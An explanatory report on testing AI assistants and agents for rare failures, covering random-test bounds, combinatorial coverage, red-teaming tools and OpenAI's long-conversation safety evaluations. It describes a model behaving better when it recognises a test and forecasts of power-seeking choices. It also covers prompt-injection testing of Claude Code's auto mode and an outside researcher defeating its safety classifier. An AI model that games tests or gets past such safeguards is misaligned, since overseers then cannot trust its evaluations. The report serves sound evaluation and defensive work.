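Whether a failure rate of one in a million is low enough for a chat assistant depends on how many people use it, though most developers would be delighted with that rate.

Suppose a certain combination of conditions occurs once in 10 million conversations, and the assistant always fails when it does. The chance that a million random tests would include it at least once is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 10%, so the tests would probably all pass. But at a billion conversations a day, the assistant would fail in this way about 100 times a day.

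| Clean random tests | 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound still allows | Chance that the tests included the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 3,000 | 10% |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 100 | 95% |

The tester with a million clean results was right to put the failure rate below three in a million, since the true rate was thirty times lower. But that bound still allows several serious failures a day. The developer can't easily go from the third row to the fourth either, because a person or a program has to judge 30 million answers, and the oracle's false alarms could make the three or so real failures hard to find.

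A tester who suspects the combination can create it and find the fault with one test. Random testing is this inefficient only for failures nobody has thought of, which are the ones it was supposed to catch.

### No successful attack in 720 attempts

A recent test of an AI agent shows how much the bound can depend on what counts as a test. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can run commands and change files on a user's computer. In its auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's environment, so the user no longer has to approve every step. Anthropic made this mode the default for most subscribers in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

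One danger is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test for this with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. The testers ran each scenario ten times. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

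If all 720 runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario use the same attack, so they are likely to have the same result. In the extreme case, where each scenario either always succeeds or always fails, nine of its ten runs add no information. That leaves 72 independent tests and a bound of 3/72, or about 4%.

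For the cases in between, a common approximation is that if the results of two runs of the same scenario have correlation *ρ*, 720 runs count as about 720/(1 + 9*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 131, which gives a bound of about 2.3%. The results can't be used to estimate *ρ* because every run had the same outcome, leaving no variation to measure, so 4% is the more cautious bound. The repeats were still useful because a single run can miss an attack that works only some of the time.

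The clean result carries some weight because a rival system failed part of the same benchmark, and a test that every system passes would have told customers much less. Against OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with automatic review on and 19.03% with full access, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026).

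Neither 0.4% nor 4% applies to other kinds of scenarios. Both figures are calculated as if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks users will face, but attackers have no stable mix of attacks to sample from. They choose whatever works and can repeat a successful attack thousands of times. Two other tests of auto mode show how much the choice of cases matters. In an experiment with paid testers, auto mode would have caught 89% of dangerous commands, while human reviewers caught 13.6%. Against simulated cyberattacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, helped to design, it missed 7% even after improvements, as Help Net Security reported.

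Willison wanted more independent confirmation before he would believe that Anthropic had solved the problem. Later that month, an outside researcher attacked one of the same models in auto mode and succeeded in more than half of a small number of runs, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. This doesn't contradict the earlier result of zero successes, since every attack can fail in one set of scenarios while different attacks succeed in another.

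### Forecasting failures from near misses

All the bounds so far use only whether a test passed or failed. With a language model, testers can also measure how close it came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used this to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

A query's *elicitation probability* is the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison gas. A query that the model almost always refuses may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Testers can calculate the probability of a specific harmful sentence from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, without waiting for the model to produce the sentence.

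Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. It is a rough guide to the most dangerous query among *n*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions the highest values follow a simple law:

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* / *n*ᵏ

The researchers estimated the constants *C* and *k* from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in their test set, then applied the formula to larger values of *n*. In the following invented example, −ln *Q* shrinks by a quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

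| Number of queries | −ln *Q* | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 100,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |

A test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly be clean, but the developer can already use the first two rows to estimate what to expect in the fourth. The developer can also estimate the chance that at least one query in the whole deployment gets a harmful answer. That chance can be high even when no single query is very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

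To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from as few as 100 queries and compared them with results from sets of up to 90,000. When they predicted the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very inaccurate. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the most dangerous ones.

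Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, although a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In that experiment, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The forecasts were also fairly accurate about when an assistant's setup instructions would lead it to choose a power-seeking option, but only in multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does when it acts freely.

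The forecasts assume that deployment differs from the test only in size. This assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model or users find new purposes for it. The researchers also checked predictions only up to a thousand times the size of the test, because producing billions of queries for comparison would have cost too much. They expect the method to work at larger scales, and it may, but Butler and Finelli's warning about extrapolation applies here too, since a curve that fits the data may bend beyond the range that can be checked.

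The method also works only if the tests include near misses. If each condition in a combination makes the assistant slightly more likely to fail on its own, ordinary tests will contain traces of the problem. But suppose a harmful answer gets out only when both filters and the review queue are degraded at once. Queries sent while everything works normally may give no hint of this, and the curve through the ten worst of them would predict nothing unusual.

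### Systems that recognise a test

Even a huge random sample is misleading if the system behaves differently during tests. In 2015, US regulators revealed that many Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. The cars had excellent test records but emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the law allowed.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model could learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, because test conversations may contain clues such as an implausibly neat dilemma or a company that doesn't exist. If the model behaves better whenever it picks up such clues, only the tests it fails to recognise count as evidence about real use. Suppose it recognises 90% of them. Then only 1,000 of 10,000 clean tests count, and the upper bound on the failure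 rate rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. If it recognises all of them, the clean record puts no bound on the failure rate in real use.

Testers can't just discard the tests a model recognises, because its output may not show that it recognised them. Drawing tests from past conversations with real users removes many of the clues that they are tests and brings them closer to the operating profile. This is harder for an agent that can delete files or spend money, because testers usually have to confine it to a simulated environment, which may itself be a clue.

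## How are dangerous untested combinations found?

A tester who suspects a dangerous combination can often check it with a few tests, so the hard part is working out which combinations to suspect. There are several ways to do this, and they differ mainly in what the tester must know at the start.

### Measuring what a suite leaves out

Many teams have a test suite that has grown over years and don't want to replace it with a covering array. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues suggest measuring which combinations the old suite contains, then adding tests for those it lacks (*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*). This requires only the existing tests and a list of factors.

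Suppose the chat assistant's team has six tests, all questions about medicines. The first is the ordinary case, and each of the others changes one condition.

| Test | Language | Framing | Emotional state | Output filter | Review queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | plain | calm | normal | normal |
| 2 | Swahili | plain | calm | normal | normal |
| 3 | English | fiction | calm | normal | normal |
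| 4 | English | plain | in crisis | normal | normal |
| 5 | English | plain | calm | degraded | normal |
| 6 | English | plain | calm | normal | degraded |

Testers call this design *base choice*. If only test 4 fails, the team knows that the crisis triggered the failure. The design also finds simple faults well. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study of five programs with 128 planted faults, in which base choice found as many faults as arrays covering all pairs, with fewer tests.

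Five factors with two values each form 40 value pairs, and the six tests contain 30 of them. The ten missing pairs are exactly those in which two conditions are unusual at once. A covering array for pairs would also take six tests, so the team could have covered all 40 pairs without running more tests. Base choice misses a larger share of pairs when factors have more values. For all ten factors in the assistant's full table, it takes 43 tests, which contain 423 of the 1,070 value pairs, or about 40%.

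After crossing out any combinations that can't occur, the team can rank the missing ones by the harm they might do and by how plausible they are. Five of the ten seem most urgent:

| Missing pair | Possible harm | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| User in crisis, review queue degraded | Urgent help arrives too late | High, because a surge of crisis messages slows the queue |
| Output filter and review queue both degraded | A harmful answer meets two weak layers in a row | High, because one data-centre fault can cause both |
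| Swahili, user in crisis | Emergency advice is wrong or missing | Moderate |
| Swahili, fiction | A disguised request succeeds | Moderate, because an attacker can choose both |
| Fiction, user in crisis | The assistant takes a real plan for a story | Moderate |

The other five each combine one degraded layer with Swahili, fiction or a crisis. Another team might order the rows differently. A team that multiplied the frequencies of the two conditions would probably rank the first two rows too low, because the conditions in those rows tend to occur together.

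Even large test suites can miss combinations. Kuhn and colleagues developed their measures for spacecraft software, where engineers had written more than 7,000 tests for each of three systems. In one system, which had 82 settings, the tests lacked at least one combination of values for 18% of the pairs of settings, although a pairwise array might have covered them all with only a few dozen tests. The engineers had designed their tests to check normal operation, fault scenarios and performance, so the gaps don't mean they did poor work.

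The assistant discloses a lethal dose only when Swahili, fiction and a degraded output filter occur together. Tests for the ten missing pairs could all pass without including that triple. The team would also have to measure three-way coverage. Its six tests contain 40 of the 80 triples.

### Reasoning from hazards

Nancy Leveson's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) starts from the harm and works back to the combinations that could cause it. It requires knowledge of how the system works, but no existing tests. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. Next, they draw a diagram showing which people and components control which others. For each control action, they ask in which situations it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, they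 work out how each dangerous case could come about. Such a case can arise even if no component fails, in keeping with Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety.

In the assistant's review queue, one control action is the reviewer's release of a waiting answer. The third step of STPA gives:

| How the release could go wrong | Situation in which this is dangerous |
|---|---|
| The reviewer doesn't release the answer | The user has taken an overdose, and the answer contains correct emergency advice |
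| The reviewer releases the answer | The answer gives a lethal dose to someone who presented the request as fiction |
| The release comes too late or out of order | The user has sent another message in the meantime, and the old answer appears below the new question |
| The release lasts too long | One approval also lets through all later answers in the same conversation |

The first row leads to a user in crisis and a slow queue, a combination that the six tests lacked. The third leads to a case that can't be represented in the assistant's table of factors. A user might ask whether a painkiller is safe to take with coffee and then, while the answer waits for review, ask whether it is safe to take the rest of the packet. The reviewer then releases the first answer, "Yes, that is safe." Although the model answered correctly and the reviewer was right to approve the answer, the user may read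 it as a reply to the second question and die.

An analyst asking the same questions about Waymo's remote confirmations would have had to consider one that comes too late, and might then have asked what happens when hundreds do, though this is easy to say in hindsight. STPA doesn't provide probabilities, and its results depend on the analysts' imagination. Two teams can produce different lists, and neither team can tell what both have missed.

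The car industry has a standard for dangers that arise without a fault. ISO 21448 (2022) covers the *safety of the intended functionality*. It deals with hazards that occur because a working system isn't good enough for the situation, or because people misuse it in a foreseeable way. It divides scenarios into four groups, shown here with examples from the assistant:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
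|---|---|---|
| Known | A question about a dose in Hindi that the assistant has answered well in tests | The disclosure of a lethal dose in Swahili, once the team has found it |
| Unknown | An untried combination that the assistant would handle well | An untried combination in which the assistant would do harm |

Developers shrink the known hazardous group by improving the system's design or restricting its use. They shrink the unknown hazardous group by searching for hazardous scenarios, and each one they find moves into the known group. A manager who counts only known hazards may therefore think the system is getting worse when the search is working.

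Nobody can count the unknown dangerous scenarios, but random tests from the operating profile can put an upper bound on how often they occur in total. If no such scenario appears in n tests, the bound is about 3/n at 95% confidence. The tests can't show how bad the worst scenario is.

### Filling a grid with machine-written tests

Combinations can't be tested until they are turned into messages. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them. It combines 14 harmful subjects with six writing styles (slang, dialect, technical terms, role-play, misspellings and questions) and five persuasion techniques, such as citing an expert, for a total of 420 combinations. GPT-3.5 wrote three messages for each combination with the help of examples and, in one version, a search of recent news. GPT-3.5 also served as the test oracle, judging whether each answer was safe.

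A grid gives every subject equal weight, unlike many collections of test messages. Ugarte and colleagues found that only one of 839 drug-related entries in one large collection mentioned fentanyl, though they describe it as the leading cause of drug deaths.

They sent the 1,260 messages to seven models and compared the results with those for 1,260 messages from an existing collection. On five models, at least two of the three versions of ASTRAL more than doubled the number of unsafe answers found. The best version found 22% more on Llama 3 and 31% more on Vicuna. The news search had the largest effect on Llama 2, where it raised the number of unsafe answers from 21 to 54. The researchers suggest this was because the messages written with the news search concerned events more recent than the model's training.

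Ugarte and colleagues found that role-play was the most effective style, followed by technical language, while the choice of persuasion technique made little difference. Their grid covers every combination, but they reported these effects one factor at a time, so the published totals don't show whether, for example, role-play was dangerous only with certain subjects.

The smaller totals are also uncertain. On 706 answers that people had checked, GPT-3.5 was right 93% of the time, and it wrongly flagged about 2.4% of the safe answers. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 30 of 1,260 safe answers, more than the 21 failures first counted for Llama 2. The checked answers all came from GPT-3.5, so its accuracy on other models' answers may differ.

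A full grid soon becomes too large. Adding the assistant's 20 languages would raise the number of cells from 420 to 8,400. Ugarte and colleagues suggest covering arrays for bigger grids. Even with covering arrays, the method would run as many tests on cells where the model always refuses as on cells where it often fails.

### Searching where the system looks weak

An evolutionary search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, built one for applications based on language models. Three of the four researchers work at BMW, and one of the systems they tested was its in-car assistant. The search runs as follows:

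1. The program picks 20 random combinations of features, such as subject, politeness, slang and missing words. A language model writes a message for each.
2. The system under test answers, and a judge model scores each answer. In the safety tests, the scale runs from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).
3. The program selects combinations with low scores as parents, swaps some of their features and occasionally changes one at random. "Italian restaurant, rated 4" and "German bar, rated 5" might produce "Italian bar, rated 5".
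4. It tests the new combinations, keeps the worst-scoring ones and repeats until the time is up.

This helps only if the combinations close to a failure also tend to score badly. If a failure produces no warning signs until three conditions coincide, the search can find it only by luck, and a forecast based on near misses would not predict it either.

Sorokin and colleagues compared STELLAR with ASTRAL, random tests and a method based on combinations of four features. In the safety tests, each method had two hours per model, with six runs. On average, STELLAR's tests exposed failures at 2.2 times the rate of the best alternative. The share of STELLAR's tests that exposed a failure ranged from 27% on GPT-5-Chat to 80% on Mistral 7B.

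However, many of those failures may be variations on one weakness. To measure variety, the researchers pooled the failures from all methods, sorted them into clusters of similar messages and counted how many clusters contained failures from each method.

| Model | STELLAR | Groups of four | Random | ASTRAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 98% | 96% | 96% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 93% | 78% |
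| Qwen 3-8B | 86% | 91% | 91% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 90% | 92% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 88% | 89% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 79% | 89% | 89% | 56% |

Random tests reached at least as many clusters as STELLAR on five of the six models. Sorokin and colleagues reply that variety means little on the weaker models, where failures are easy to find, and that STELLAR led on the model that was hardest to break. Its lead there was two percentage points. STELLAR is probably better for a developer who wants many examples of a known weakness, but someone looking for unknown combinations may do better with random tests first. The researchers had not set up STELLAR's search to favor variety, and they suggest trying this next.

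The judge's errors also affect the count. It achieved an F1 score of 0.79 on safety questions, where 1 would mean that it flagged every unsafe answer and no safe one. A search for low scores also favours messages that the judge tends to score too low, so the failures it finds may include more false alarms than those found by a random test.

The results from BMW's assistant are more persuasive because a person examined them. The researchers sorted the failures from all methods into nine types and showed them to an expert with seven years' experience of testing AI systems. He considered all nine realistic and most severe. Two had never come up in testing before. In the first, a distorted request made the assistant misunderstand the name of a place. In the second, the assistant showed the driver technical text meant for the software. STELLAR found 83% of the failures of the first type and 60%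 of the second.

### Taking the factors from inside the model

ASTRAL and STELLAR vary features that people chose. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the factors from the model's own activity. They ran 100 harmful messages through an open model and recorded its internal state in four middle layers. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the 64 directions along which these states varied most. Some directions match recognisable subjects, such as weapons or self-harm.

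Wei and colleagues then measured how strongly each message in a test suite activated each direction. One of their six coverage measures is for pairs of directions. The 64 directions form 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs, and the suite covers a pair if at least one message strongly activates both. This resembles pairwise coverage, except that nobody has to name the factors.

A good coverage measure should rise when a suite gains successful attacks and hardly change when it gains paraphrases or harmless messages. The researchers tested for this on three models with about seven billion parameters. On one benchmark, the average of their six measures rose by 7.7% with added attacks, 1.7% with paraphrases and 0.8% with harmless messages. Older measures, which count active artificial neurons, rose by 22% with harmless messages, so a tester could have raised them without adding any attacks.

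The pair measure performed less well on its own. On the Qwen model, the original suite already covered all the pairs, so coverage could not increase. On Vicuna, successful attacks raised pair coverage by 10.4%, but ordinary harmful requests raised it by 12.7%. In a case study, the message with the highest pair score was a harmless question about protecting user data from hackers, which covered 276 pairs by itself. A high score may mean only that a message touches on many sensitive subjects.

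The directions also reflect the 100 messages that produced them. When Wei and colleagues measured suites on subjects absent from those messages, the measures of combined concepts fell by about a third. They regard this as an advantage because a team can aim the measure at the subjects it cares about, but it is a serious limitation for someone looking for dangers nobody has considered.

The method requires access to the model's internal states, which companies with closed models rarely give to outsiders. The study's largest model had 13 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the measures work on the biggest models.

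### Auditing a benchmark for agents

For an AI agent, the order of actions matters as well as the wording of the request. Many developers test agents on published safety benchmarks. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked what these benchmarks leave out.

A language model first listed sequences of actions that a real user might cause an agent to take, and where each could go wrong. The agent might find two matching records and pick one without saying so, act on outdated information, or fail to check the result. The model then turned each sequence into concrete tasks for different kinds of user, none of whom had to be malicious. In one task, the agent replied to the correct invoice but took the payment link from a different email thread, which might have come from a fraudster.

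Chen and colleagues determined whether a benchmark already covered a task by converting the benchmark into rules. For each test case, a language model wrote a rule that would have prevented the unsafe behaviour. The researchers reduced these rules to a short list and added them to the agent's instructions one at a time, removing any task the agent now handled safely. The *uncovered rate* is the share of all generated tasks that remained unsafe after they added the last rule.

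They generated 500 tasks for each of 12 environments, such as email, travel or shopping, drawn from three benchmarks.

| Model behind the agent | Lowest uncovered rate | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.8% | 78.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.6% | 63.2% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2% | 34.6% | 19.0% |

The paper's summary reports an uncovered share of more than 20%. That is true of the average of two models, but the rate was below 20% in 17 of the 36 combinations of model and environment. Chen and colleagues also tested five stronger models in five environments. Rates ranged from 6.6% to 13.4% for GPT-5 and from 27.8% to 46.4% for Qwen3-32B.

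The uncovered rate depends on the model as well as the benchmark. In the same travel environment, it was 8% for GPT-5 and 46.4% for Qwen3-32B. A task can remain unsafe because no rule covers it, or because the agent ignores a rule that does. But a capable model may also apply a rule to cases its author never considered, which partly explains GPT-5's low rates, according to Chen and colleagues.

The measured rate also depends on the judge. In the email environment, GPT-4o mini's rate fell from 56.4% to 45.8% when GPT-4.1 judged the same behaviour. Both figures are well above zero, so the benchmark certainly had gaps, though their exact size is unclear.

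Chen and colleagues found that the uncovered rate rose as they generated more tasks and then levelled off. One possible reason is that the generator had stopped producing new kinds of tasks, and a different generator might find more uncovered cases. In five of the 36 comparisons, an older method that started from categories of risk had a higher uncovered rate than their method.

### Changing the course of a conversation

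ASTRAL and STELLAR send a single message per test, but a conversation can become dangerous even if no single message looks dangerous. Anthropic published a paper on this gap on 13 November 2026, according to Business Standard. In the paper's example, a user says he wants to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each of his questions may appear harmless, but together they reveal an attempt to prepare a romance scam.

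A fixed script is a poor test of how a model behaves over a conversation, because a real user's next message depends on the model's last answer. Testers also cannot script every possible conversation. If the user can choose among five kinds of message at each of ten turns, there are 5¹⁰ possible sequences, or almost ten million. Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and respond to what the tested model writes. Repeated runs can then develop differently, and the tested model fails if any of its answers is inappropriate.

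That rule makes long conversations hard to compare with single messages. Suppose a model fails on 1% of messages, regardless of what came before. The chance of at least one failure in a 20-turn conversation is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To find out whether earlier turns do affect later ones, a tester can send sets of 20 similar messages, each in a separate conversation, and count how often a set contains at least one failure. If 20-turn conversations fail more often than these sets, the difference comes from the course of the conversation.

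Anthropic also criticises tests that count every refusal as a success, even when the user has suicidal thoughts and needs support. It wants tests to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. It also recommends that experts such as psychologists help define a good response, because a judge model without their guidance might pass a harmful answer that includes a warning.

The argument is convincing, but the romance scam example doesn't show how often such conversations succeed. A simulated user also tries only approaches based on its training and instructions, and someone in a real crisis may write in a way that no model would imitate.

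### Learning from use

Real users produce combinations that no tester thought of, but some of those users may be harmed before anyone notices. Near misses can reveal dangerous combinations without anyone being harmed. Pilots and air traffic controllers have reported near misses confidentially to a NASA-run system since 1976.

In the chat assistant, a near miss is a harmful draft that three layers let through and the fourth stopped. The team can record the factor settings for each near miss and compare them with ordinary traffic. Suppose Swahili and fiction occur together in 0.1% of conversations but in 4% of the near misses caught by the output filter. The pair is then 40 times as common in those near misses as in general use, and only the output filter is stopping the harmful drafts. An obvious next test is the same pair with the output filter degraded, the three-factor combination in which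 the assistant discloses the lethal dose.

This record can't include harmful answers that all four layers missed. User reports reveal some of them, but someone who wanted the harmful answer has no reason to complain, and someone in crisis may be unable to. Reports help only if someone acts on them. San Francisco's dispatchers had trouble with Waymo's hotline six months before the power cut.

Outside testers bring different assumptions, which may be more useful than extra tests by the same team. One company's 720 attempts to break through Claude Code's auto mode all failed, but an independent researcher then succeeded in a few runs. Observing real use can also improve the other methods. Sorokin and colleagues chose their style features for the BMW assistant partly by reviewing how drivers phrase their requests.

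### Comparing the methods

Of these methods, only a simulated user could find the fault behind the delayed answer about the painkiller. It would have to write again before the answer arrived, in a test that included the queue. Coverage measurement would miss the fault because no factor in the table describes a second message sent during the wait. ASTRAL and STELLAR would miss it because they send one message and judge the answer, which was correct here. RACC would show nothing unusual because the fault is in the queue, not the model. The near-miss record would be empty because no layer blocked anything.

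STPA found the fault without running the software, so it can't show whether the software really behaves this way. It is also poorly suited to discovering that a model's refusals are weaker in Swahili, because nobody can deduce that from a diagram of the system. A grid of tests or a search that includes languages could find that weakness in an afternoon.

When two methods find some of the same failure modes, the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose one method finds 30 failure modes, another finds 20, and six are on both lists. The second method found six of the first method's 30, or a fifth. If it also found a fifth of all failure modes, there are about 100 in total. The team has found 44 of these, so about 56 remain.

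The estimate assumes that the two methods find failures independently. Like safety layers, they probably aren't independent, because some failures are easy for every method to find. The overlap is then larger than chance would produce, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out failures that neither method could find, so a team should treat the 56 as a minimum.

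## How is a test suite extended after a failure is discovered?

Dozens of conditions are present when a system fails, and most of them have nothing to do with the failure. A team that adds only the original case to its test suite protects users against little more than an exact repetition. To protect them against similar failures, the team has to work out which conditions mattered and then test situations close to the original.

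Suppose the chat assistant's team receives a complaint about a conversation in Hindi. The user mentioned early on that she was desperate, then spent 40 messages writing a short story with the assistant's help. When she asked how the heroine would end her life, the assistant described a method, and none of the four layers stopped it. Web search was on, and the review queue was degraded.

### From one failure to a family of tests

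The team first tries to reproduce the failure. It saves the whole conversation, the model version and the state of each layer, then replays the final request. Because the model's output is partly random, only 30 of 100 replays fail. The team needs this failure rate to tell whether a repair has lowered it.

The team next traces the failure to its cause, a step called *fault localisation*. It sets one condition at a time back to its ordinary value and replays each version 20 times.

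| Change to the original conversation | Failures in 20 replays |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| English instead of Hindi | 7 |
| Web search off | 5 |
| Review queue normal | 6 |
| Plain question instead of fiction | 0 |
| User calm instead of desperate | 0 |
| Request in the first message instead of after 40 | 0 |

The failure seems to need the fictional framing, the distress and the long conversation. If changing one of them had made no difference, the conversation would still have failed 30% of the time, and the chance of 20 clean replays would have been 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%. Five replays per row would have been too few, because a conversation with that failure rate has a 17% chance of passing all five.

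Changing one condition at a time can miss a cause when two conditions can replace each other. If the failure needed either Hindi or a degraded queue, changing only one would have no effect, so both would look irrelevant. The team therefore also resets all the apparently irrelevant conditions together and checks that the conversation still fails about as often as before.

A program can shorten a long input that causes a failure. In *delta debugging*, developed by the computer scientist Andreas Zeller, the program splits the input into parts and removes one at a time. If the failure still occurs, it leaves that part out. When it can't remove any more parts, it splits the rest more finely and continues until every remaining piece is necessary for the failure. In 2002, Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt reported that the Mozilla browser had crashed after 95 user actions, and that their program found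 three that were enough to crash it.

Cutting a conversation is harder, because the assistant's later answers may respond to messages that were removed. The team can also replace messages. If 40 messages about the heroine's garden produce the same failure as the original 40, the failure depends on how far back the user mentioned her despair and very little on the content of the story.

The team then varies the neighbouring factors to see how far the failure extends. It chooses four subjects, five languages, two framings (fiction and hypothetical case), two emotional states (upset and in crisis) and three lengths (20, 40 and 80 messages). These make 240 combinations, but a covering array of 20 tests includes every pair of values. The team might find that the failure mode is broader than the complaint suggested, because hypothetical cases fail as often as fiction, but also narrower, because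 conversations of 20 messages hardly ever fail.

The new tests should include cases where the assistant ought to help, such as a calm novelist working on a dark chapter or a desperate user who asks for a crisis line after 60 messages. Otherwise, an assistant that refused to discuss anything sad would pass every test.

Before anyone starts on a repair, the team puts some of the tests aside. Suppose it has written 60 conversations that should fail in the same way. It adds 40 to the suite as regression tests, which the developers can see, and a separate group keeps the other 20. These need different plots and preferably different authors, because the same story with new names would be little more than a repeat. After the repair, the results are:

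| | Failed before the repair | Failed after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 40 visible conversations | 24 | 1 |
| 20 held-back conversations | 12 | 6 |

The repair removed 96% of the failures the developers could see, but only half of those in the held-back conversations. The assistant probably learned something about those 40 stories as well as what the developers wanted to teach it. If the developers now use the six remaining failures to improve the repair, the held-back conversations will no longer be independent evidence, and they will have to write new ones.

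The team also reruns the whole suite, because the repair may have undone an earlier one. A few failures are weak evidence that it did. If each of 2,000 old tests fails 1% of the time, about 20 will fail in a typical run, mostly different ones each time. The team therefore has to compare failure rates before and after the repair. A single pass is equally weak evidence that an old failure has been fixed. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a conversation's failure rate is about three divided by the number of runs, if none of them fail. The team therefore needs about 300 clean runs to be 95% confident that the conversation fails less than 1% of the time.

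### OpenAI's tests for sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a real failure much like the invented one. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline when a user first spoke of suicide, but give an answer that violated its safeguards many messages later. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers had missed some content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated its severity. If both failures happen in the same conversation, neither layer stops the answer.

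Two months later, OpenAI extended its tests, as *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains. It already tested every new model on suicide and self-harm, and it added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental-health emergencies such as psychosis and mania to these standard tests. It also built a set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to make the model fail, and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations.

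By then OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model. The table compares the August and October versions, using OpenAI's figures for difficult test conversations and its estimates for real use.

| Area | Undesired answers in tests, August | October | Reduction in tests | Estimated reduction in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
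| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

In the two new areas, the model improved more on the tests than in real use. Overfitting to the tests would produce this pattern, but so might a different mix of conversations in the tests. The estimates for real use are also uncertain, because only about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and OpenAI says such conversations are hard to detect. Clinicians who judged the same answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how reliably answers can be graded.

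In November 2025, the new tests detected a decline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives these shares of acceptable answers (a system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests):

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 25.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November | 88.3% | 94.5% |

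The share of unacceptable answers on mental health roughly doubled between October and November, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and on emotional reliance it almost quadrupled. OpenAI called both changes slight and released the model, GPT-5.1 Instant. Its early measurements with real users suggested a small improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. The model still did far better than the August version, so the release may have been defensible. Somebody has to decide how large a decline on a regression test should stop a release.

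OpenAI's older tests used a fixed conversation and graded only the model's last answer. In March 2026, the company added tests in which a simulated user responds to the model, and it began grading every answer, according to its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026). It did so partly because some earlier tests had *saturated*, meaning that models scored so well that the tests could no longer show progress.

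This extension proved useful in August 2026. On the fixed self-harm tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.4%, about the same as its predecessor's 93.7%. On the evolving conversations, it scored 90.1% and its predecessor 96.7%, a statistically significant drop that the older tests alone would not have shown. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which reports these figures, adds that undesired answers about self-harm had not increased in trials with real users. The simulated users may have been more difficult than real ones, or the trials may have been too small to show a rare problem. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference.

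Outsiders can't reliably compare these scores over time. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.1% on the evolving self-harm conversations in the March document and 81.6% in the August one. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and data change, and that its comparisons may use later versions of the older models. It also runs its standard tests on the model without the other safeguards, so the scores measure one layer of ChatGPT.

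### Waymo's school buses and floods

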